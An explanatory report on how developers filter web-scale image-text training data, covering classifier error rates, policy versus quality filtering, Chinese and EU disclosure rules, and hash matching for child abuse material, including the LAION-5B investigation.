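# Filtering inappropriate and policy-violating items from web-scale training data: what is removed, who decides, and what it does to the model

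## What training-data filtering is and how it is described

Training-data filtering means removing items from a dataset, or treating them differently, before a developer trains a machine-learning model on it. Developers of image generators and of chatbots that accept pictures take much of their data from the open web. This data includes pornography, images of violence, advertising, hateful material and some images that are illegal to possess. There is too much data for staff to check by hand, so the filtering is largely automatic, and it misses some unwanted items and removes some harmless ones.

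The basic unit is the image-text pair, which is one image and the caption or alt-text found with it. Alt-text is the short description a web page includes for people who cannot see the picture. A web-scale dataset contains hundreds of millions or billions of these pairs. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes a public collection of 5.85 billion.

### What models learn from the pairs

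CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a model commonly used to filter web data. It scores how well an image and a text match, using one network for images and another for texts. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers, which places images and texts in one space where they can be compared. *Generative Models* (2026) explains that, for a batch of N pairs, the networks compute the similarity of every image with every text, and training raises the scores of the N true pairs and lowers those of the mismatches. A batch of 1,000 pairs yields 1,000 matches and 999,000 mismatches. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced the original CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs from the web. It could then sort images into classes without further training. A user writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog"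 or "a photo of a cat", and picks the one most similar to the image.

A text-to-image model generates an image from a written description. It learns which kinds of picture go with which wording, and its output tends to reflect the mix of its training data, including its biases. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes this tendency in the company's image generator.

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. Developers usually build one by connecting an image encoder to an existing language model, then training it on image-text pairs so that it learns to link what is in a picture to words it already handles. *Data Processing Techniques for Modern Multimodal Models* (Li, Ding and Chen, 2024) compares the filters used for a dozen or so well-known models. It lists a filter for NSFW material ("not safe for work", a loose label for sexual and sometimes violent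 or shocking content) for every image generator, but none for the vision-language models, which often used smaller curated datasets. This difference has since become less clear. For example, *MindVL*'s developers (2025) scored the web image-text pairs for their vision-language model for pornography and violence.

### From web page to training set

Suppose a shop's website shows a woman in a red swimsuit, with the alt-text "red swimsuit sale". The image and its alt-text can enter a dataset through a program that reads the pages stored in Common Crawl, a public web archive, collects the address of every image that has alt-text, and tries to download the image. In *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) found about 88 billion candidate pairs this way, tried to download some 40 billion and obtained 16.8 billion.

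The other common source of training data is an export from a platform. *RedCaps* (Desai, Kaul and colleagues, 2021) took 12 million pairs from the discussion site Reddit. Pinterest built *PinCLIP* (2026) on its users' posts, and Meta's researchers started from over 100 billion images and videos on Facebook and Instagram for *Xray-Visual Models* (Mishra, Lin and colleagues, 2026). An export can include information that a crawl lacks, such as votes and moderation flags. A moderation flag is a label that the platform, its moderators or the uploader attached to an item under the platform's rules.

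After collecting the data, developers check it for illegal content, above all child sexual abuse material (CSAM). They usually do this by hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with a list of fingerprints of known illegal files. The swimsuit photograph matches none of them. It also has no moderation flag, because it came from a shop's own site, so the next stage that could remove it is the classifier. A classifier gives each image an unsafe score (p_unsafe) from 0 to 1, and the developer removes images that score above a chosen threshold, which puts photographs with a lot of bare skin at some risk. Gadre and colleagues applied one classifier to the captions and another to the images, and removed about 19% of their pairs. Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026), in *MONET*, ran three image detectors and removed a picture if any one of them flagged it.

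An image-text pair that passes the earlier filters then goes through a quality filter. Typical criteria are resolution, a predicted aesthetic score, the presence of a watermark, and the CLIP similarity of image and text. Schuhmann and colleagues discarded about 90% of 50 billion candidates with the similarity test. A swimsuit picture with the alt-text "Red swimsuit sale" might pass this test, but would probably fail if its alt-text were "IMG_0412".

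The last filtering step removes duplicates, because a generator is more likely to reproduce an image that appears many times in its training data. If forty shops use the same manufacturer's photograph, only one copy should remain. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) reports that in a typical crawl, exact matching removes 3–5% of records and a search for near-copies removes about 8% more. Many developers then replace the alt-text with a caption written by a vision-language model, so only the image from the original pair is used in training.

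Real pipelines run these stages in different orders, and the order affects what the published counts mean. Aubin and colleagues began with 2.9 billion pairs and applied the resolution and aesthetic tests first to the two largest sources, to avoid wasting computing power on images they would discard anyway. About 3% of those two sources survived. The safety filters then ran on a merged pool of 121.1 million and removed 2.5 million images, or 2.1%. That percentage applies to large, attractive images and is a poor guide to the raw web, because the earlier tests had already removed any small or ugly pornographic images and counted them under resolution or aesthetics.

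### Policy filters and quality filters

Policy filtering removes an item because a rule set by law, a platform or the developer forbids its use. Quality filtering removes an item because the developer thinks it is unhelpful for training. For the RedCaps dataset, Desai and colleagues dropped posts that their authors or moderators had marked NSFW, which is policy filtering, and posts with fewer than two upvotes, which is quality filtering.

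Either a policy filter or a quality filter could remove a shop's photograph of a swimsuit. A nudity classifier might flag it, or a rule against promotional material might exclude it for the word "sale". A quality filter would remove it if it had a low resolution, a watermark or a vague caption. The effect on the model is the same, but the two kinds of removal need different justifications. A developer can defend a quality filter with a test score. Mishra and colleagues, for example, dropped poorly matching pairs, adjusted the training objective, and saw accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, rise from 71.7% to 72.8%. To defend a policy filter, the developer has to show that the removed items broke the rule, which a test score cannot establish.

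Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) argue in *Who's in and who's out?* that developers choose CLIP cut-offs to raise scores on particular benchmarks, so "high quality" comes to mean "useful for those benchmarks". Quality filters can also let harmful content through. The same paper found large quantities of images from sexually explicit websites in data that had passed both an NSFW filter and a CLIP filter. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), a comparison of filters for language-model data, found that the quality filters it examined did not necessarily remove harmful text.

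Technical reports often describe quality filtering and policy filtering together. *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) covers corrupted images, mismatched captions and breaches of "basic safety and policy requirements" in one sentence. *Fanar 2.0* (2026), on a set of Arabic-language models, lists blurry, off-topic, NSFW and watermarked images as targets of a single step that kept about 37% of the collection. A table in *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) shows one source shrinking from 1.95 billion records to 1.19 billion but doesn't break down the removals by reason. These figures don't show how much policy filtering took place. *GPIC* (Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues, 2026) gives separate figures for each filter. Of 110 million openly licensed images from Flickr and Wikimedia, the visual-quality filter removed about 0.3% and the safety filter about 0.35%.

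### What can happen to a flagged item

Developers most often delete flagged items, though they have three alternatives. Training adjusts a model to reduce its total error, the sum of wᵢ × ℓᵢ over all items, where ℓᵢ is the model's error on item i and wᵢ is that item's weight. Every weight is normally 1, and deleting an item sets its weight to 0.

An item with a weight between 0 and 1 counts for less in training. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested a version of this on text in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, multiplying each sentence's contribution by exp(R/β), where R is minus the probability that the sentence is toxic and β is an adjustable setting. With β at 1, a sentence with a toxicity probability of 1 counts about 0.37 times as much as a sentence with a probability of 0.

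Tagging and keeping means labelling an item but leaving it in the data, and it takes two forms. Schuhmann and colleagues stored NSFW scores alongside their pairs so that developers using the dataset could decide what to drop. Korbak and colleagues put the label in the training text itself, with a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence, and then prompted the finished model with the "good" marker. Its output had an average toxicity of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary training, although the models were tiny by current standards (124 million parameters). *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) uses a similar method for hazardous biology. A special marker precedes dangerous sentences in training, and the provider withholds that marker when the model is in use. The method assumes that outsiders cannot access the model's weights.

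The remaining option is to set the item aside for later training. One reason OpenAI gave for filtering DALL·E 2's data aggressively was that adding images later is much easier than making a model forget them. Developers can also use set-aside data as negative examples. *DETER* (2026), a text study with medical knowledge as its test case, removed medical documents from ordinary training and used some of them to push the model away from that knowledge.

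Some developers edit unsafe items instead of removing them. For *Safety Pretraining* (2025), researchers used a language model to rewrite unsafe web text with added context and warnings. In terms of the weights given to data items, this deletes the original item and adds a new one.

### Counting the errors

Four measures help describe how well a filter works. The base rate is the share of policy-breaking items in the data before filtering. Recall is the share of those items that the filter flags. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that break the policy.

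Take 1 billion images, of which 1% are unsafe, and a classifier with 95% recall and a 2% false positive rate.

| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 9.5 million | 0.5 million | 10 million |
| Acceptable | 19.8 million | 970.2 million | 990 million |
| All | 29.3 million | 970.7 million | 1 billion |

Precision is 9.5 out of 29.3, or about 32%. Two-thirds of what the filter removes is acceptable, even though it removes only one acceptable image in fifty. The reason is that acceptable images outnumber unsafe ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces a large pile. With base rate b, recall r and false positive rate f:

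precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

The same classifier would reach 84% precision on data with a base rate of 10%, and under 5% where the base rate is 0.1%.

When Desai and colleagues built the RedCaps dataset, they avoided NSFW forums, dropped posts flagged as NSFW, and then ran an image detector over the rest. The detector flagged 87,000 images, well under 1% of the collection. They reviewed 5,000 of these and found that 65 were NSFW, a precision of about 1%. The earlier steps had already excluded most NSFW images, so there were few left to detect.

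A classifier's accuracy on a test set can be a misleading guide to its performance on web data. DataComp's image classifier, trained on a roughly even mix of safe and unsafe images, was right on 97.4% of its held-out test images. On 40,000 random web images, it flagged 14.4%, while Google's commercial tool flagged 3.5%. If Google's tool was right, at least three in four of the classifier's flags were false alarms. The share of a dataset flagged as NSFW is therefore not the share that is actually NSFW. A classifier with a 2% false positive rate will flag about 2% of a dataset that contains nothing unsafe.

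The contamination rate is the share of unsafe items in the data that a model actually trains on. In the example it is 0.5 million out of 970.7 million, or about 0.05%. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, define it formally as

p(D) = (1/N) × Σ A(xᵢ)

where N is the number of images and A(xᵢ) is 1 if a chosen labeler calls image i unsafe and 0 otherwise. The choice of labeler matters a good deal. A developer who measures contamination with the same classifier and threshold that did the filtering will always get zero, since every image it would flag is gone. Friedrich and colleagues started with 7.94 million AI-generated images, and their main classifier put 1.2% of them in the unsafe class. When they counted every image that any of four classifiers flagged, the share was 14.7%.

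Wrong removals are not random, so they change the mix of images in the training set as well as the number. Most of the RedCaps detector's false alarms were harmless pictures in pink and beige tones, so dropping them makes such pictures rarer. A difference in the mix of items between two sets of data is called a distribution shift. The term applies to the difference between the data before and after filtering, and also to the difference between a model's training data and what its users later ask of it.

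## Deciding what to remove, and who decides

A filter's precision and recall both depend on which items the policy forbids. Removing a Renaissance nude is correct if the policy forbids all nudity, but a false positive if it forbids only pornography. A usable policy defines each category precisely enough that two people looking at the same image-text pair would usually agree on whether it breaks the rules, but published policies often fall well short of this.

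### What a policy has to cover

Developers have the least choice about illegal content. CSAM is the clearest case, since most countries forbid possessing it and storing a dataset that contains it can be a crime. Other illegal material is harder to recognise. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The template's examples of illegal content include child abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised use of works protected by intellectual property rights. An ordinary holiday photograph could fall into the last category, depending on the licence, the country and the exceptions in copyright law, and a classifier can't work out any of these from the picture.

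Developers of image generators remove sexual content mainly to stop their models from producing pornography, especially fake pornography of real people. A rule against nudity would also remove a photograph on a hospital's website that shows women how to check their breasts for lumps, but a rule against images with a sexual purpose would keep it. A policy can also separate sexual images from the other material that NSFW can cover. For LAION-5B, Schuhmann and colleagues used one classifier for pornographic and sexualised images and another, Q16, for other inappropriate material such as harm, exploitation and degradation. People browsing the dataset could switch either filter on or off.

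Violent and hateful material is removed because a model may learn to produce threatening or degrading images from it, and the caption can matter more than the picture. A photograph of dead civilians in a bombed street might illustrate a newspaper report or circulate on an extremist forum with a caption celebrating the killing. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a set of rules from China's cybersecurity standards committee, lists 31 risks in training data and generated content, including the "promotion" of violence, terrorism and ethnic hatred. Under that wording, a filter should remove the forum's image and caption but keep the newspaper's. An image classifier that doesn't process captions will treat the two alike. Q16 also detects objects, symbols and text, so it could flag a history site's photograph of a Nazi banner.

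Advertising, spam and self-promotion do less harm, and are usually removed because they teach a model little. A banner whose alt-text is a string of search keywords is a clear case, but a customer's photograph of a new kettle with a review recommending it is harder to judge. The review may describe the picture well, and nobody can tell from the image and text alone whether the seller paid for it.

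Written rules against promotional items are hard to find. TC260's list has a heading for commercial violations, but the entries under it cover matters such as trade secrets and unfair competition and don't mention advertising or spam. The Commission's form gives logos and brands as examples of ordinary image content. Schuhmann and colleagues noticed search-engine keywords and product tags in some LAION-5B captions and released those captions with the rest. When promotional pairs disappear from a dataset, a quality filter or a platform's spam rules probably removed them.

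China has an explicit policy for removing political content. The first heading in TC260's list is content that violates "the socialist core values concept", which includes incitement to subvert state power, undermining national unity, and harming the image of the state. Developers also may not train on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity laws. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, published an English version of a related draft standard, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*. The translators' introduction explains that safety in this sense includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

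A poster calling for the government's overthrow plainly breaks this policy. A news photograph of villagers protesting about a polluted river is harder to classify. An official could decide that it harms the state's image, even though it doesn't incite anyone to subvert the state, and a cautious developer might remove it for that reason. But developers can't remove everything related to these subjects, because TC260 also requires them to test their models on ordinary questions about topics including China's political system, history and ethnic groups. A model may refuse no more than 5% of these questions.

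Judgements about what is offensive also vary from country to country. Schuhmann and colleagues named "the diverse opinions of different cultures" as one reason their classifiers could not be perfect.

If the villagers' faces are recognisable, the protest photograph is also personal data. Developers remove personal data to comply with privacy law and to prevent a model from reproducing someone's details. The decision is easy for a scanned passport but harder for a photograph of a crowd. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), a Chinese national standard, requires developers to obtain each person's consent or have another legal basis. Nobody can ask everyone who appears in a billion web images, so a developer who relied on consent alone would have to drop most photographs of people.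 The standard also recommends removing identifying details, which for images could mean blurring faces.

### Who controls the definitions

Legislators decide which content is illegal, but they usually leave others to find it. For CSAM, child-protection organisations compile the lists used in hash matching, so their analysts decide what that filter removes.

Companies that will have to follow the rules often help write them. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei Cloud helped draft TC260's document, alongside a research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security. The European Commission received over 430 responses to a consultation before it drew up its form.

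Platforms moderate content with their own users in mind, before AI developers filter it. A site's rules exist to keep it lawful and pleasant to use, and its moderation flags come with the exported data, whether or not the AI developer would have made the same decisions.

Dataset builders choose the sources, filters and thresholds for everyone who later trains on their data. An AI developer can filter a public dataset again, but can't easily recover what the builder deleted. The developer still makes the final decision about what its own model trains on, and usually knows best what the model is for.

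The makers of ready-made classifiers also have considerable influence over what is removed, though policies rarely mention them. A developer who reports removing "NSFW content" with a downloaded nudity detector has adopted the judgement of whoever labelled the detector's training images. Detectors can disagree widely. Gadre and colleagues found that theirs flagged about four times as many web images as Google's.

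Reflection, an American AI company, describes a large open-weight language model in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The company tested text-quality classifiers on a small set of deliberately difficult web pages, including well-written ones on taboo subjects. The score was the chance that a classifier would rank a good page above a bad one, so guessing would earn 0.5. FineWeb-Edu, a widely used public classifier, scored 0.517, DCLM, another public one, scored 0.648, and Reflection's own scored 0.913. The result shows how badly a classifier built elsewhere can fit a developer's policy, although Reflection chose the test pages and wrote the definition of quality, which favours its own classifier.

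A developer can check this beforehand by running the classifier on examples it has collected itself, such as the hospital photograph and the newspaper's picture of the bombed street. A borrowed detector may also cover only part of the policy. A nudity detector, for example, can't identify defamation or the unauthorised use of a person's likeness, which are both among the 31 risks that TC260 requires classifiers to cover.

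### Tagging or deleting

Dataset builders and developers disagree about what to do with items that are offensive but legal. Schuhmann and colleagues tried to filter illegal content out of LAION-5B and kept the rest. Their classifier tagged 3% of the images as NSFW, or roughly 175 million if the rate holds across the whole dataset. They kept these images partly to encourage research on dataset curation, since researchers need examples of offensive material to study it. They also argued that the right selection depends on the task. Someone training a pornography detector, for example, needs pornographic images.

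Tagging also makes a classifier's mistakes visible and reversible. A researcher who suspects that the classifier flags too many medical images can open the tagged images and count the medical ones. If the developer deletes flagged images instead, outsiders can't check them, and the developer may have kept only a total of how many were removed.

The argument for deleting offensive items before release is that the result then doesn't depend on how careful each later user is. Schuhmann and colleagues recommended using LAION-5B in its original form only for academic research. They warned against relying on the tags to create a "production-ready" subset, and encouraged developers to publish which subsets and tagged images they had used. Users were not obliged to follow this advice. They also reported that Stable Diffusion, a publicly available image generator, had been trained on subsets of the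 data.

A developer training its own model has further reasons to delete. Users and regulators will hold it responsible for what the model produces. As OpenAI has pointed out, adding images later is also easier than making a model forget them. The developer can keep the removed items in a private archive, so a mistaken deletion can be undone.

Tagging therefore makes most sense for a research dataset with many kinds of user, while deleting suits a developer building one product. CSAM is an exception, because publishing it is illegal even with a tag. The choice is harder for a public dataset that companies are likely to use for products. Its builder could publish a filtered version by default and give researchers the tagged remainder on request. This would keep most of the research value and prevent careless users from training on everything.

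### China's limits on training data

China regulates the content of training data directly. TC260's February 2024 requirements apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China. A company must assess its compliance and submit the report when it registers a service with the authorities. If it does the assessment in-house, its legal representative and the others responsible must sign the report.

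Two national standards followed in April 2025 and took effect on 1 November. GB/T 45652 is the training data specification that contains the rule on consent. GB/T 45654, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), turns TC260's document into a standard and covers the whole service.

All three documents restrict "illegal and unhealthy information", which mainly means 29 of the 31 listed risks. The other two concern inaccurate or unhelpful output in services such as medicine. Developers must filter all their training data, using methods such as keywords, classifiers and manual checks. GB/T 45652 requires models or similar mechanisms that recognise sensitive images. TC260 also requires a keyword list and recommends that it have at least 10,000 entries and be updated weekly.

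The documents then set several numerical tests.

| What the developer or assessor checks | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source, before and after collection | Random sample, no size given | No more than 5% illegal or unhealthy |
| Data after filtering (GB/T 45652 only) | At least 1,000 items | None, unless recorded and kept out of training |
| Training data, by hand | At least 4,000 items | At least 96% clean |
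| Training data, by keywords and classifiers | At least 10% of the data | At least 98% clean |

GB/T 45654 applies the last two tests to each type of data separately, so a large amount of clean text can't make up for a poor image collection.

The 5% limit applies to whole sources, which under GB/T 45654 can be website domains, data suppliers or open-source datasets. If 6% of a website's content is unacceptable, the harmless 94% is excluded too. LAION-5B would count as a single source, and its 3% of NSFW-tagged images would not take it over the limit by themselves, but content in other categories might. The 29 risks include intellectual property infringement, and if assessors counted every unlicensed photograph as an infringement, few web crawls would pass. They presumably count more narrowly, but the list doesn't specify how.

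A dataset can pass the manual check with a good deal of unsafe material in it. The check allows up to 160 bad items in a sample of 4,000, or 4%. A dataset with 3% bad items would almost always pass, and one with 5% would almost always fail, whatever its size. The previous section's example dataset of 1 billion images, 1% of them unsafe, would pass before any filtering.

The automatic check has a different weakness, because TC260 does not require the developer to test the dataset with a classifier other than the one used to filter it. The classifier in that example would flag about 2.9% of the unfiltered images, so the dataset would fail. After filtering, the same classifier would flag nothing, and the dataset would pass with half a million unsafe images still in it.

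The check of 1,000 filtered items in GB/T 45652 is much stricter. If 1% of the images were unsafe, the sample would almost certainly contain some. After the example filter had reduced the share to 0.05%, the sample would have about a 60% chance of containing none. An unsafe image in the sample isn't a failure if the developer has recorded it and kept it out of training.

It is uncertain how strictly the authorities apply these requirements. The translators of GB/T 45654 doubt that its stricter measures can be enforced, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. The standard also puts the list of risks and the methods for the last two tests in appendices marked "for reference". In TC260's earlier document, the list was a binding appendix and the two tests were in the main text.

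### What developers disclose

The EU's form sets no limit on illegal content in training data. It has a single box near the end for a "general description" of the measures a developer took to avoid or remove such content. The examples given are blacklists, keywords and classifiers. The instructions describe these measures as "advisable" when the data is likely to contain illegal material. Developers don't have to reveal trade secrets or details of their internal practices, nor do they have to report the number of items removed, the thresholds or the error rates.

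The box covers only content that is illegal under EU law, so a developer can remove all legal nudes and war photographs without mentioning it there. The form also leaves out data selection meant to improve a model's abilities, so developers don't have to report quality filters. They report the size of an image collection only by choosing one of three ranges, the largest being more than 1 billion images.

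According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers who fail to publish a summary can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, but models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Few developers had published a summary before enforcement began. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for summaries and found four, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, SpeakLeash and Bria AI, but none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). On the part of the form that includes illegal content, the four summaries scored between 92% and 100% for transparency. A similar document that accompanied Microsoft's Phi-4 model scored 52%. The high scores mean that developers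 filled in that part of the form properly, but they don't measure how well the filters worked, because the form requires no figures on that.

Developers' technical reports can be just as brief. The *Beam Model Technical Report* covers safety filtering before training in a single paragraph. Reflection removed duplicates, filtered out NSFW content and scrubbed sensitive personal information. The paragraph does not define NSFW or give a threshold or a count of what the filter removed. It adds that future filtering will include detection designed for individual harms, which suggests this filter was fairly general.

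Reflection gives much more detail about quality filtering. Its English web text began at 100.8 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Removing near-duplicates cut this to 47.0 trillion, simple rules to 14.9 trillion, and a quality classifier to 6.7 trillion. For the detector that finds blank pages in scanned documents, the company reports 98.2% precision and 96.5% recall, with 0.06% of clean pages wrongly flagged. People outside the company can't work out how often a filter mistook a page for pornography.

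In Reflection's tests, the finished model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures don't show what the data filter contributed, because after the main training the company also trained the model to refuse harmful requests.

Builders of public datasets tend to disclose more. Chandrasegaran and colleagues published a separate removal figure for their safety filter, and Schuhmann and colleagues released their classifiers so that others could run them and dispute their decisions. Without publishing its data, an AI developer could name the classifier and threshold for each category, give the number of items removed, and report the precision on a hand-checked sample. Reflection's figures for blank pages show that a commercial developer can measure its filters this way and publish the results.

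## Removing illegal images with hash lists

Developers can check most filters by having staff look at a sample of the flagged images, but they can't lawfully do this with CSAM. David Thiel, a Stanford researcher who investigated LAION-5B, said in an interview (Hendrix, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, 2023) that people who worked with the dataset had suspected for some time that it contained illegal images. He said nobody had measured the problem because they couldn't lawfully search for the images and anyone who came across one had to report it.

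In the United States, internet companies must report suspected CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that Congress set up to receive such tips (Michigan Public, 2026). Thiel said that legislators usually had deliberate possession in mind, and that nobody was sure how the law applies to accidental possession, such as a thousand illegal images among nearly six billion on a set of hard drives.

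A filter for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) has to work without anyone at the company opening a picture. Hash matching does this by comparing the images' digital fingerprints, called hashes, instead of the images themselves.

### Exact and perceptual hashes

An exact hash, also called a cryptographic hash, is a short string of characters that a program computes from the bytes of a file. MD5 and SHA-1 are common kinds. Identical files have the same hash, and nobody can rebuild an image from its hash, so an organisation can share a list of hashes without sharing any images.

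False matches are extremely unlikely. MD5 has 2¹²⁸ possible values. If a developer compared 5.85 billion images with a list of 16.2 million hashes, the expected number of accidental matches would be

(5.85 × 10⁹ × 1.62 × 10⁷) / 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3 × 10⁻²²

Exact hashing misses altered copies. If ten websites copy a shop's photograph of a kettle and each saves it at a different size, the ten images look alike but their files have unrelated hashes.

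A perceptual hash describes what the picture looks like, so copies of the kettle photograph get similar hashes. A simple version shrinks the picture to a small grid of grey squares and records, at 64 points, whether one square is lighter than the next. A resized copy might differ from the original at two or three points, while an unrelated picture would differ at about 32. The program counts the differences and reports a match if the number is within a set limit.

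The limit matters a great deal when the list and the dataset are both large. Suppose the hashes of unrelated pictures were random, and a developer compared the same 5.85 billion images with the same 16.2 million entries. A limit of five differences would produce about 43,000 false matches. A limit of ten would produce about 870 million, or 15% of the dataset. Real systems, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, use longer hashes and make far fewer mistakes than this simplified example, but a looser limit still catches more altered copies and flags more innocent pictures.

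### Who keeps the lists

The main lists belong to non-profits that process reports of child abuse online. These non-profits include NCMEC, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P). Unlike AI developers' staff, their analysts are allowed to examine reported images. When they confirm that an image is illegal, they add its hash to the list.

Someone still has to decide which images belong on a hash list. The Internet Watch Foundation first gave LAION, the German non-profit that published LAION-5B, a list of 1.5 million hashes. A month later it supplied a broader list of 2.2 million, which included hashes of images that are less obviously illegal.

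A list can only find images that someone has already reported and an analyst has confirmed. A new photograph isn't on it, and neither is an image that an AI model generated this morning. The filter's recall is therefore the product of two numbers:

recall = k × m

A hash filter's recall, the share of a dataset's illegal images that it catches, equals the list's coverage multiplied by the match rate. Coverage is the share of those illegal images that are on the list in some form, and the match rate is the share of those listed images that the matching catches. If a list covered 60% of the illegal images and the matching caught 90% of those, recall would be 54%. A developer can estimate the match rate by resizing and cropping harmless pictures and testing whether they still match their originals. Nobody can measure coverage, because nobody has counted the illegal images that are missing from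 the lists.

Classifiers can help find CSAM that isn't on a hash list. Thorn, a child-safety organisation, has one that estimates how likely an image is to be CSAM, but a person with the legal authority to view the image still has to confirm the result.

### The LAION-5B case

LAION did not use these organisations' lists when it built LAION-5B. It wrote its own filters, which it called "rigorous" in a statement on its website (LAION, 2023). According to Thiel, the filters used a machine-learning model to compare each image with keywords, some of which were legal terms that a model doesn't learn from pictures. He thought the filters had removed some illegal material, but that LAION could have removed every known illegal image during collection if it had consulted a child-safety organisation. LAION's leaders had known since 2021 that illegal images might get into their datasets, according to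 public chats described in 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*.

Thiel's team at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research centre on the misuse of technology, began its investigation in September 2023 after an outside party raised concerns. The team combined perceptual and exact hash matching with classifiers (Thiel, 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*). LAION-5B consists of links and captions, not images, so the team could submit a link to the PhotoDNA service, which fetched the image and checked it. The team sent suspected images to C3P for confirmation where possible. The researchers viewed no abuse content, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

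They found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside experts validated 1,008 of them, or about one in every 5.8 million entries in the dataset. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reported that the team had examined just over 32 million entries, about 0.5% of the total. The team chose those entries as the most likely to be illegal, so the result can't be multiplied by 200 to get a figure for the whole dataset. About 30% of the links it checked were already dead. Thiel therefore put the true number at least 30% higher than the number found, and his "gut feeling" was that it could be two to five times higher.

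LAION withdrew its datasets on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. It later complained that it had learned of the findings from a Bloomberg journalist rather than from the researchers, who had known about the links for weeks or months. The withdrawal could not affect copies that people had already downloaded or models, such as Stable Diffusion, trained on parts of the data.

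Thiel pointed out that if LAION published a new version of the dataset with only the few thousand illegal links missing, anyone could compare it with the old version and obtain a list of those links. LAION therefore removed tens of millions of other links at the same time, using classifier scores and keywords, so that the illegal ones are a tiny fraction of the difference.

The new version, Re-LAION-5B, came out on 30 August 2024. In early 2023 LAION had computed exact hashes of the images in its dataset for a different purpose, to detect whether anyone had tampered with them. It could now compare those hashes with the lists without opening a link. LAION (2024) reported these results:

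| Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Matching links |
|---|---|---|
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Stanford Internet Observatory | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| Total, counting each link once | | 2,236 |

LAION removed all 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had reported as validated. As a precaution, it also removed links from a separate collection of 399 supplied by Human Rights Watch. The collection contained nothing illegal but potentially exposed children's private information.

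### Is 2,236 an upper bound?

LAION described 2,236 as a "strict upper bound" on the number of links to potential CSAM known to the IWF and C3P in July 2024. It argued that the two organisations' lists, with over 16 million hashes, cover everything they knew about. Many of the matching links are probably dead, because the organisations work to get such images taken down. Stanford had found 1,008 live links in December 2023, so LAION estimated that the other 1,228 were dead. It concluded that its figure "clearly refutes" claims that the dataset contained many thousands of links to suspected CSAM.

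The conclusion is stronger than the evidence allows. An image that no analyst has seen can't match a list, so the search can't show how many unknown illegal images LAION-5B contained. LAION states the bound only for known material, but a claim about the whole dataset also needs an estimate of the unknown material.

LAION's results also suggest that the search missed some known images. Of the 2,236 links, at least 1,089, nearly half, matched only Stanford's hashes, even though Stanford supplied about 3,000 hashes and C3P and IWF together supplied over 16 million. One likely reason is that LAION used exact hashes, while Stanford had also used PhotoDNA, which can recognise a resized or re-saved copy. Some of the images may not have been on the C3P or IWF lists when Stanford found them, and some may not be illegal, since outside experts had validated only part of Stanford's collection. Stanford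 checked a very small share of the dataset, and LAION's search would have missed altered copies in the rest.

Whether a link still works matters to someone who plans to download the images today, but not for working out what went into existing models. A developer who downloaded the images in 2022 may have received many that have since disappeared, and a model trained on that download learned from them.

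Thiel's guess of two to five times what his team found would be roughly 2,000 to 5,000 images, if he meant the validated ones. LAION's figure falls near the bottom of that range. Both numbers imply that illegal images made up less than one in a million entries, though neither is a measurement of the whole dataset. That rate would be negligible for most other categories, but it isn't acceptable here because each image is illegal to possess and shows the abuse of a real child.

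LAION concluded that classifiers and keyword filters alone can't keep CSAM out of web-scale data, and advised dataset builders to get hash lists from organisations such as the IWF and C3P. Perceptual matching during collection would be even better, because the developer has every image available then and can catch altered copies of known images.

### Amazon's reports

Amazon scanned its training data this way in 2025. It reported hundreds of thousands of items of suspected CSAM to NCMEC that year and removed them before training its models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026). Until that story appeared in January 2026, most people who followed the subject thought the reports were about AI-generated images.

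The confusion came from NCMEC's reporting form, which has a single box marked "Generative AI". According to its technical instructions, the box is for files that a company believes AI produced. Companies also tick it for other things, such as a user's written request for illegal images or an attempt to upload a known one. Amazon ticked it for files it had found in training data.

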